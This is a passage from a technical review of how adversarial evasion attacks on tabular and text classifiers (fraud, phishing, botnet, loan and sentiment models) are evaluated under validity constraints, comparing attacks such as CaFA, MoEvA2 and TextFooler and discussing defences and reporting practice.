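| Strict | 12 | 0 | 12% |

The loose list is complete but not sound, so it counts some impossible records as successes and overstates the classifier's fragility. The strict list accepts only possible records, but it rejects more than half of the real successes, so it is sound but not complete. The two errors can also cancel in the success rate. A list that accepts 15 possible records and 15 impossible ones gives the correct rate of 30%, even though half of the successes it counts are fake.

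A loose list does more harm when the attack uses it while searching, because the search then targets any record that the list accepts, including impossible ones that an ordinary attack would rarely produce.

### Rules written by hand

Only 13 of the 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues enforced relations between features as well as ranges, types and immutability. Ranges and types usually follow from how the developers built the features, but relations take more work to specify. Fourteen studies wrote them by hand from domain knowledge, and five extracted them from data.

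A validity check based on an exact equation, such as the instalment formula for loans, still needs a tolerance. The formula gives 332.143 for the earlier loan of 10,000, but the instalment in the lender's file is 332.14. Requiring exact equality would reject this real loan, while a tolerance of 10 would accept the altered instalment of 325.

Handwritten rules can also reject records that are unusual but possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured soundness on a bank's marketing data using four "golden" rules from earlier work by two of the group. One rule requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married 40-year-old student could exist.

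Validity rules sometimes can't be written because nobody knows what the features mean. One of the card-fraud datasets that Zeng and colleagues use has anonymised features of this kind, so they had no relations to check and counted every altered record in it as valid.

### Rules learned from data

Valiant's 1984 algorithm starts with every rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a training record breaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to produce the simpler rules they tried with CaFA. Each of these rules lists feature values, and a record must match the list in at least one feature. Continuous features must first be sorted into a few bins, four each for the bank data, so the rules can't detect a change within a bin.

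The form of the rules lets some impossible records pass. With 11 features of four values each, a rule names one value per feature and forbids every record that matches none of them. These records make up (3/4)¹¹, or about 4%, of all combinations. A rule is kept only if no training record falls in that region, so smaller impossible regions remain allowed. A single faulty training record can also eliminate a useful rule.

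Denial constraints, the rules CaFA mines, tolerate a few exceptions and need no bins. But to keep mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each feature only with the same feature in another record. Once the other record is fixed, a rule can only forbid a combination of conditions on individual features, such as "feature 1 is at least 1 and feature 2 is above 0". It takes many such rules to approximate even a limit on the sum of two features, and an equation like the instalment formula is harder still.

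Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness as the share of unaltered test records that a list accepts. For soundness, they took accepted records, changed a value at random so that it broke a golden rule, and counted how many of the changed records the list rejected. These are the results for the bank data:

| List | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
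| Denial constraints, short list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium list | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, long list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the medium list because it had the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two measures. It still rejects more than one in nine real bank records. A list of the same size for the income data rejects 15.3% of real records, so a test would count that share as invalid even if nothing had been altered.

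The soundness figures are probably too high for judging attacks. A random value often breaks a rule by a wide margin, whereas CaFA's attack moves an ordered feature by at most 1/30 of its range before the repair, and small violations are harder to catch. The test also covers only four golden rules, so a list can score 100% and still miss other impossible records.

The choice of list had a large effect on measured success. The table shows the valid success rates of CaFA's attack, in the version that alters few features, against neural networks:

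| Data | Valiant's rules | Denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Income | 83.2% | 32.4% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues saw the same effect when they only varied the number of denial constraints on the bank data. As the F1 score rose from 13% to 80%, the attack's success fell from about 78% to about 30%. The true rate could be on either side of 30%, since the better list still accepts some impossible records and rejects some real ones. (Researchers disagree about whether learned constraints make a classifier more robust in themselves.)

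### From vectors back to pages

A more direct test of a constraint list is to try to build the objects that the accepted vectors describe. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for 11 real phishing pages that their detector had caught. They ran several attacks on each page's feature vector, then tried by hand to build a working page with the altered features. With CaFA, they evaded the detector for up to six of the 11 pages (about 55%).

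CaFA's vectors were easier to realise than those of earlier attacks, but the mined constraints don't explain the improvement, because a version of CaFA that ignored them and altered only a few features did just as well. The mined list included coarse rules, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. A vector repaired to satisfy the list could therefore still be impossible to realise.

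With only 11 pages, each page accounts for about nine percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that no page with those features exists. The test still revealed a weakness that the valid success rates couldn't show, because the same mined rules were used to repair the vectors and to check them.

### Resemblance is not validity

Thirteen studies in the review rely at least partly on implicit enforcement. Most of them train a generative model on real records and assume that its output will follow the same rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues doubt this assumption. They cite *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024), in which up to 99% of the generated samples broke constraints.

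*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) found similar problems with several standard generators. One of them, WGAN, broke at least one rule in 22.8% of its records on the easiest dataset, 47.5% on Lending Club loans and 100% on house sales. Adding a layer that enforces the rules eliminated the violations. These models were producing ordinary synthetic data. There is even less reason to expect records to follow the rules when an attack also pushes them towards a decision boundary and doesn't enforce those rules.

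### When validity is a matter of degree

A record can satisfy every rule and still seem implausible to an expert. Only 11 of the 53 reviewed studies considered this, and their criteria ranged from rounding whole numbers to measuring the distance to the nearest training record.

In AURORA, Silva and colleagues weight each altered record's contribution to an attack's success by its distance from the original. A record counts fully if that distance is within a threshold, which is 2 per categorical feature plus the absolute medians of the numerical features. The weight falls to 0.55 at one and a half times the threshold and 0.1 at twice the threshold, and approaches zero beyond that.

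This works well against gross violations, such as the connection in eight states at once, but small ones can get through. Silva and colleagues add a penalty for broken one-hot blocks, but by their description only when a record is already beyond the threshold. A card that is half Visa and half Mastercard could therefore keep its full weight if the record is otherwise close to the original. The listed penalties also don't cover relations between numerical features, so an incorrect instalment adds no penalty.

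The same difficulty affects all text attacks, because no list of rules can settle whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four constraints: the altered text should keep its meaning, remain grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look tampered with. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. For example, people who download an illegal copy of a document may not care about visible changes to it.

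Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. People rated how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one text, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

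Both attacks had used automatic checks, but with lenient thresholds. TextFooler accepted a replacement if the embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Morris and colleagues kept its search method, raised this threshold to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the embeddings of the whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%:

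| Data | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

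The word-similarity check made the most difference. Without it, success on the Yelp reviews went back up to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the sentence check and 5.8% without the grammar checker. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But such high thresholds probably also reject many good synonyms, which may partly explain the low success rates.

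The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also had the looser word check. When the experiment used the same constraints for both search methods, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones. However, it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model.

### Inputs that fool the checker

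The sentence check is itself a neural network, so it can make mistakes that an attack exploits. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changed its answer, but the checker still rated the two sentences as similar, so a tester would have recorded an error by the classifier. Morris calls an input that fools the checker a second-order adversarial example, to distinguish it from a first-order example, where the checker is right and the classifier is wrong.

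To measure how easily a checker can be fooled, Morris runs two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds:

1. An ordinary attack replaces words with synonyms until the classifier errs, using the checker to filter the results.
2. A second attack replaces at least three words with antonyms and succeeds if the checker still accepts the text.

The constraint robustness curve plots the success rate of the ordinary synonym attack against that of the antonym attack as the threshold varies. A good checker has thresholds that let through many synonym attacks but few antonym attacks, so the curve rises steeply. The summary score, ACCS, is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. In Morris's example, an area of 0.105 with maximum rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A checker that lets in all the antonym attacks at once scores 0.

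Morris compared two checkers on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which was designed to evaluate generated text, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher in all nine cases, though in one the difference was only 0.001. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, which Morris takes as a sign that most published adversarial texts expose real errors by the classifier.

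That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the curve counts every accepted synonym attack as a genuine first-order example, although the human ratings showed that synonym swaps often change the meaning. Comparing the success of two attacks also doesn't measure what share of one attack's results is genuine.

### People and language models as judges

Later studies asked people to judge altered texts, with mixed results. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 participants about more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine word-based attacks. Participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged language-model prompts altered by attacks that the researchers had tuned to preserve meaning. The volunteers accepted at least 85% of these prompts as keeping their meaning.

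Automatic scores can differ widely from human judgement. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an attack that scored well on automatic measures, but human judges found that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack chose replacements using a language model that predicts which words fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Nearly all the judged texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced larger changes.

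Whether readers notice a change is a separate matter. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Human readers had trouble finding synonym substitutions in the papers even when they knew the text had been altered.

Since human judges are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models instead. *LBA* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to assess the meaning and fluency of altered texts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such judges with two human annotators on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 and 0.639 on whether two texts were equivalent, and 0.799 and 0.860 on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The judges were therefore less reliable on equivalence, the question that decides validity.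 An attack that queries such a judge many times will also tend to find texts that the judge wrongly accepts, so testers should have people check a sample of the final successes.

### What to report

The way a tester counts invalid records can change the result as much as the constraint list does. In the invented example from the background section, 12 of 100 attacks gave a valid flip, 68 gave an invalid flip, and 20 didn't flip the label. Assume that the 20 unflipped records are valid:

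| Treatment of invalid records | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12/100 | 12% |
| Divide valid flips by all flips | 12/80 | 15% |
| Discard them | 12/32 | 37.5% |

Discarding invalid records can also make a vulnerable classifier look safe. Zeng and colleagues measured how well a neural network ranked bad loans above good ones, using PR-AUC, which is higher for better rankings. An unconstrained attack lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.105, but it returned to 0.306 when they discarded the invalid records. An attack that respected the constraints from the start also lowered it to 0.105.

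For online card payments, filtering reversed the ranking of three models under a black-box attack. The neural network fell from the best score to the worst, while the tree model XGBoost rose from worst to best.

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the PR-AUC before and after the attack, the share of records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of flips that are valid. The last figure can mislead on its own. Their most restricted attack on the card payments reached 100% but produced an average of only 4.3 flips.

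To make a valid success rate reproducible, a tester should publish:

- **The constraint list**, with its tolerances, the features that the attacker can't change, and the share of unaltered test records that it accepts. This last check needs no attack and quickly reveals an overly strict list. Breaking known rules by small amounts tests for a loose one.
- **The displacement budget**, with its norm and the scaling of the features.
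- **The step rule**, meaning the step size, the number of iterations, any schedule, and the order of projection and repair. Without it, readers can't tell whether the attack could use its budget. The fixed-step PGD in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, for example, couldn't at the larger budgets.
- **The valid success rate at several budgets**, with invalid inputs counted as failures and a clear statement of which inputs the tester attacked.

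A complete result, with invented numbers, might read: "We attacked 1,000 correctly classified loans with 100 steps of ε/40 under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The valid success rate was 4% at ε = 0.05, 12% at 0.1 and 31% at 0.2. Of the unaltered test loans, 98.7% satisfy the published constraints."

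## Whether validity constraints protect a classifier

For a fixed classifier and displacement budget, a validity constraint can never make evasion easier, because it only removes options from the attacker. Researchers disagree about how many useful options remain. A failed attack can't settle the question, because the search may have missed a valid change that flips the classifier's output.

A tester can sometimes prove that no valid attack exists within the displacement budget. In the fraud-detector example, the smallest valid change has length 1.41, so the constraints protect the account completely when the budget is 1.3. Such a proof is much harder for a loan application with dozens of features, where the evidence for protection comes mostly from failed attacks.

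### The argument that constraints protect

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argued that constraints make classifiers more robust. They learned rules from data with Valiant's algorithm, ran attacks that ignored the rules, then used a solver to repair the altered records.

The experiments tested one classifier that sorts NSL-KDD network connections into benign traffic and four kinds of attack, and another that detects phishing pages. Because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, the network data were reduced from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

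The PGD attack took up to 35 steps of 0.01, enough to move a continuous feature by about a third of its range. The solver could then change at most 20% of a record's features, or two in either dataset, starting with those whose values satisfied the fewest rules.

After more than ten steps, at least 60% and as many as 82% of PGD's records broke a rule. Repairing the phishing records raised the classifier's accuracy by as much as 34 points. But Sheatsley and colleagues counted every record the solver couldn't repair as correctly classified. About 40% of PGD's phishing records were in this group, which could account for the whole gain.

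Counting invalid records as failed attacks is the right convention, but the paper's inference from the result is flawed. The paper describes its attacker as the worst case because it uses the most permissive rules its method could learn. That makes the rules a worst case, but not the search, because PGD did not use the rules and the solver did not take the classifier into account.

Their second attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of CSP's invalid records. The rules were the same for both attacks, so the difference came from how each attack searched.

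In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues also enforced the validity constraints at every step. In some cases this confined the attack to a small region around the original record, and they compared the valid set to an archipelago. An attack that takes small steps and must stay valid can't leave its island, even if another island within the budget contains valid records that would flip the classifier's decision.

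### CaFA's reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing test with CaFA, using the same kind of learned rules:

| Attack, including repair | Satisfies the rules | Satisfies the rules and has the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| CSP, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported | 100% | 60.0% |
| PGD, reimplemented | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD, with tuned settings | 100% | 67.1% |
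| CaFA | 100% | 87.6% |

The two figures in the first row are equal, so practically every PGD record that the solver repaired still fooled the classifier. The apparent protection came from the 40% that the solver could not repair. All of the CSP records satisfied the rules, but the classifier labelled 40% of them correctly.

Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute CaFA's lead mainly to its handling of features with different scales and to a repair that changes as few features as possible. Their solver also had more freedom, because it could change up to half of the features instead of a fifth. They reimplemented the earlier attack because they had no public code for it. Their version reached only about half the published success rate, so the two set-ups must differ in other ways too. Only about five points of CaFA's 87.6% come from pages that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

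The reply shows that the earlier attacks missed many records that satisfied the rules and fooled the classifier. It doesn't show that real constraints offer little protection. Learned rules of this kind accept many impossible records, and CaFA succeeded less often under the stricter denial constraints.

The same limitation applies to the large fall in severity that Grini and colleagues found after filtering. They discarded invalid records from attacks that had mostly ignored the constraints, but didn't search for valid replacements.

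### Five networks under the same constraints

The botnet data shows most clearly how misleading a failed attack can be. Each record has 756 features, of which the attacker can change 432, and must satisfy 360 relations. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues attacked five networks trained on this data with CAPGD, their adaptive gradient attack, and with the evolutionary search MoEvA2. These are the robust accuracies at a budget of 0.5:

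| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2, 100 generations | MoEvA2, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

(The last column comes from the combined attack, CAA, which runs CAPGD first.)

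Under evolutionary search, RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, 24.1% after 200 and 0.0% after 1,000, so valid flips existed for essentially every record that RLN had classified correctly. A tester who ran only CAPGD would have concluded that the constraints protected all five networks, and one who stopped the evolutionary search after 100 generations would still have thought RLN was safe.

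All five networks faced the same constraints, so the constraints alone can't explain why TabNet failed completely and STG didn't. The 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues support this, since MoEvA2 succeeded on every botnet record against a neural network but on only 5.41% against a random forest.

STG and TabTransformer may be cases where few or no valid flips exist. TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell to 86.5% when the budget was ten times as large, but STG's stayed at 95.3% at every budget and search length tested. STG learns gates that switch some features off. If the gates left on only features that the attacker can't change, no valid change could affect the score. A tester could check this by inspecting the gates, but Simonetto and colleagues don't report doing so.

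### Why the evolutionary search succeeded

MoEvA2 gives every candidate record three numbers and tries to make each as small as possible:

- the predicted probability of the malicious class, which must fall below the classifier's threshold;
- the distance from the original record, which must not exceed ε;
- the sum of the constraint penalties, which must reach zero.

In each generation, the search combines the features of pairs of candidates, randomly alters some of the features that the attacker can change, and decides which candidates to keep. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. For example, a candidate that scores (0.9, 0.1, 0) is valid but still looks malicious to the classifier, while one that scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.05) evades the classifier but slightly breaks a rule. Neither dominates the other, so the search can keep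 both and combine their features in a later generation.

MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients or a penalty weight, so it avoids the conflicting constraint gradients that hinder C-PGD and CAPGD. It can also pass through invalid records before reaching a valid one, which may let it cross the gaps between the islands of valid records that Sheatsley and colleagues described.

The valid flips for TabNet can't have been very rare, because a third attack also found most of them. BF*, a search that divides each numerical feature into bins and ignores relations between features, reduced TabNet's robust accuracy to 13.0% by finding many valid flips that the gradient attack had missed.

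MoEvA2 requires much more computation than CAPGD. With 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, it evaluates 10,000 records for every input, while CAPGD makes two runs of ten steps. On the botnet data, MoEvA2 took between 98 and 157 seconds per network and CAPGD took between 4 and 9. The 1,000-generation search that defeated RLN evaluates ten times as many candidates as the 100-generation search.

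### Tests on tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables. Its user supplies a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the model classifies new rows without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with a budget of 0.5. It left out the botnet data because neither model could handle so many features. The robust accuracies were:

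| Model and data | No attack | CAPGD | CAPGD, then MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

TabICL looks robust on the phishing data until the combined attack moves from CAPGD to evolutionary search, and even the combined attack misses some valid flips. Records that it had made against RLN reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, lower than the direct attack did. CAPGD had found nearly all of RLN's flips, so RLN's gradients led to records that fooled TabICL, while TabICL's own gradients mostly didn't. A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is a known sign of a misleading gradient, so CAPGD's failure here is weak evidence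 that the constraints protect TabICL.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and the tree model XGBoost on two collections of network traffic. For each model, it trains a small neural network to imitate the model's output probabilities, runs 50 PGD steps against the imitation, and then tries the altered records on the real model. The step size starts at ε/4 and halves every ten steps. The steps add up to about 4.8ε, so they are large enough to use the full displacement budget of ε.

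The study also includes a control that most others lack. It adds random noise with the same ℓ∞ budget and subtracts the share of labels that the noise flips from the share that PGD flips. PGD flipped more labels than noise in most settings, so the models weren't just sensitive to any disturbance. But the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, so it moves a feature by only ε/2 on average, whereas PGD tends to push features towards the edge of the budget. Moving every feature by exactly ε in a random direction would be a fairer control.

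This attack doesn't repair constraint violations and can change every feature, so its results can't show whether constraints protect these models. The researchers describe their finding as a vulnerability in model space, not as evidence that the altered traffic could exist.

Whether an attacker can change every feature matters a great deal in network traffic, because the controllability study of NSL-KDD found that about half of the features are wholly or partly beyond the attacker's direct control. In the card-payment experiment by Zeng and colleagues, freezing such fields removed most of the valid flips. Immutable features may therefore protect some classifiers more than constraints on the relations between features do, although a stronger search might have found more flips in that experiment even with the fields frozen.

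### Adversarial training

A developer who doesn't want to rely on constraints can train the classifier on altered inputs. In adversarial training, an attack generates new altered inputs as training proceeds, and the classifier learns to label them correctly. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues trained their five networks on PGD's output, then tested them with the combined attack:

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
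|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN, loans | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME, loans | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG, loans | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet, loans | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% |
| VIME, botnet traffic | 95.1% → 95.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% |

The first two networks became much more robust without losing clean accuracy. Training failed badly for STG and TabNet on the loan data, and for TabNet on the botnet data, where its clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 0.2%.

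These accuracies cover only the class that the attacker starts from, such as phishing addresses or patients who died. A network that assigned every input to that class would score 100% and be impossible to evade, but useless. TabNet's jump to 98.4% on the intensive-care data may therefore reflect more false alarms rather than better predictions. A tester needs the accuracy on the other class to distinguish the two.

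VIME's 94.0% robust accuracy on the botnet data also needs to be tested with a longer search. Undefended RLN had the same robust accuracy after a search of the same length, but a search of 1,000 generations reduced its accuracy to zero.

The protection gained from retraining also depends on which attack generated the training records. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on valid altered records, then attacked it with four times the budget used for retraining. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 94.90% after retraining on C-PGD's records, and to 85.20% after retraining on MoEvA2's own records. On the botnet data, retraining on MoEvA2's records reduced its success rate from 100% to 0.8%.

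Foundation models allow another version of this defence, which leaves the weights alone and replaces rows of the context with altered rows that keep their correct labels. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tried it with two attacks. For TabPFNv2 on the phishing data, the robust accuracies were:

| Context | Under CAPGD | Under CAPGD, then MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 25.2% |
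| Rows altered by CAPGD | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| Rows altered by the combined attack | 96.1% | 69.4% |

The defence yields a gain of less than one point when tested against the combined attack, but a developer who used CAPGD both to build and to test it would think the problem almost solved.

### Adding constraints on purpose

If constraints hinder attacks, a developer could add more of them. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues did this with new features, each calculated from a pair of existing ones. A new feature is 1 if exactly one feature of the pair is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. An altered record is valid only if each new feature still equals the value calculated from its pair.

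Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 60,000. An applicant who earns 70,000 and asks for 14,000 is above only one average, so the new feature is 1. Raising the loan to 16,000 puts both values above average, so the new feature must change to 0. The rule has no useful slope for a gradient attack to follow, because the feature stays constant and then jumps.

To limit the number of new features, the researchers built them only from pairs of the most important features that the attacker can change. After they retrained the networks with the new features, C-PGD's valid success rate on the loan data fell from 9.85% to zero. MoEvA2's fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to zero on the botnet data. For the random forests, the new features lowered MoEvA2's success rate on the loan data from 41.51% to 19.73%, and to 0.77% when the researchers also retrained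 on altered records. On the botnet data, the new features slightly raised it, from 5.41% to 6.63%.

The defence at least slows the search. MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84% in 12 generations against the undefended loan network, but needed about 100 against the defended ones.

The added constraints may not remove any real options. The lender calculates the new features from the application, so applicants can submit exactly the same applications as before. An attacker who knows the formula can recalculate the features after every change. The retrained classifier may be harder to fool, but that would be because it uses the new features, not because applicants have fewer options.

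The displacement budget may explain part of the effect. If the tester counts the new features when measuring distance, switching one from 0 to 1 makes the ℓ2 distance at least 1. The budget on the loan data was 0.2, so any change that switched a new feature would exceed it, however small the change to the loan itself. C-PGD's projection would shrink the switch to at most 0.2 and leave an invalid value, which could explain why its success rate fell to zero. Yet the switch requires no effort from the applicant, because the lender's software makes it.

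Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest a related defence that adds features whose formulas are too complicated for denial constraints to express. It would hinder an attacker who has to learn the rules from data, but not one who knows the formulas. A fair test of either defence would recalculate the added features after every change and measure distance over the original features only.
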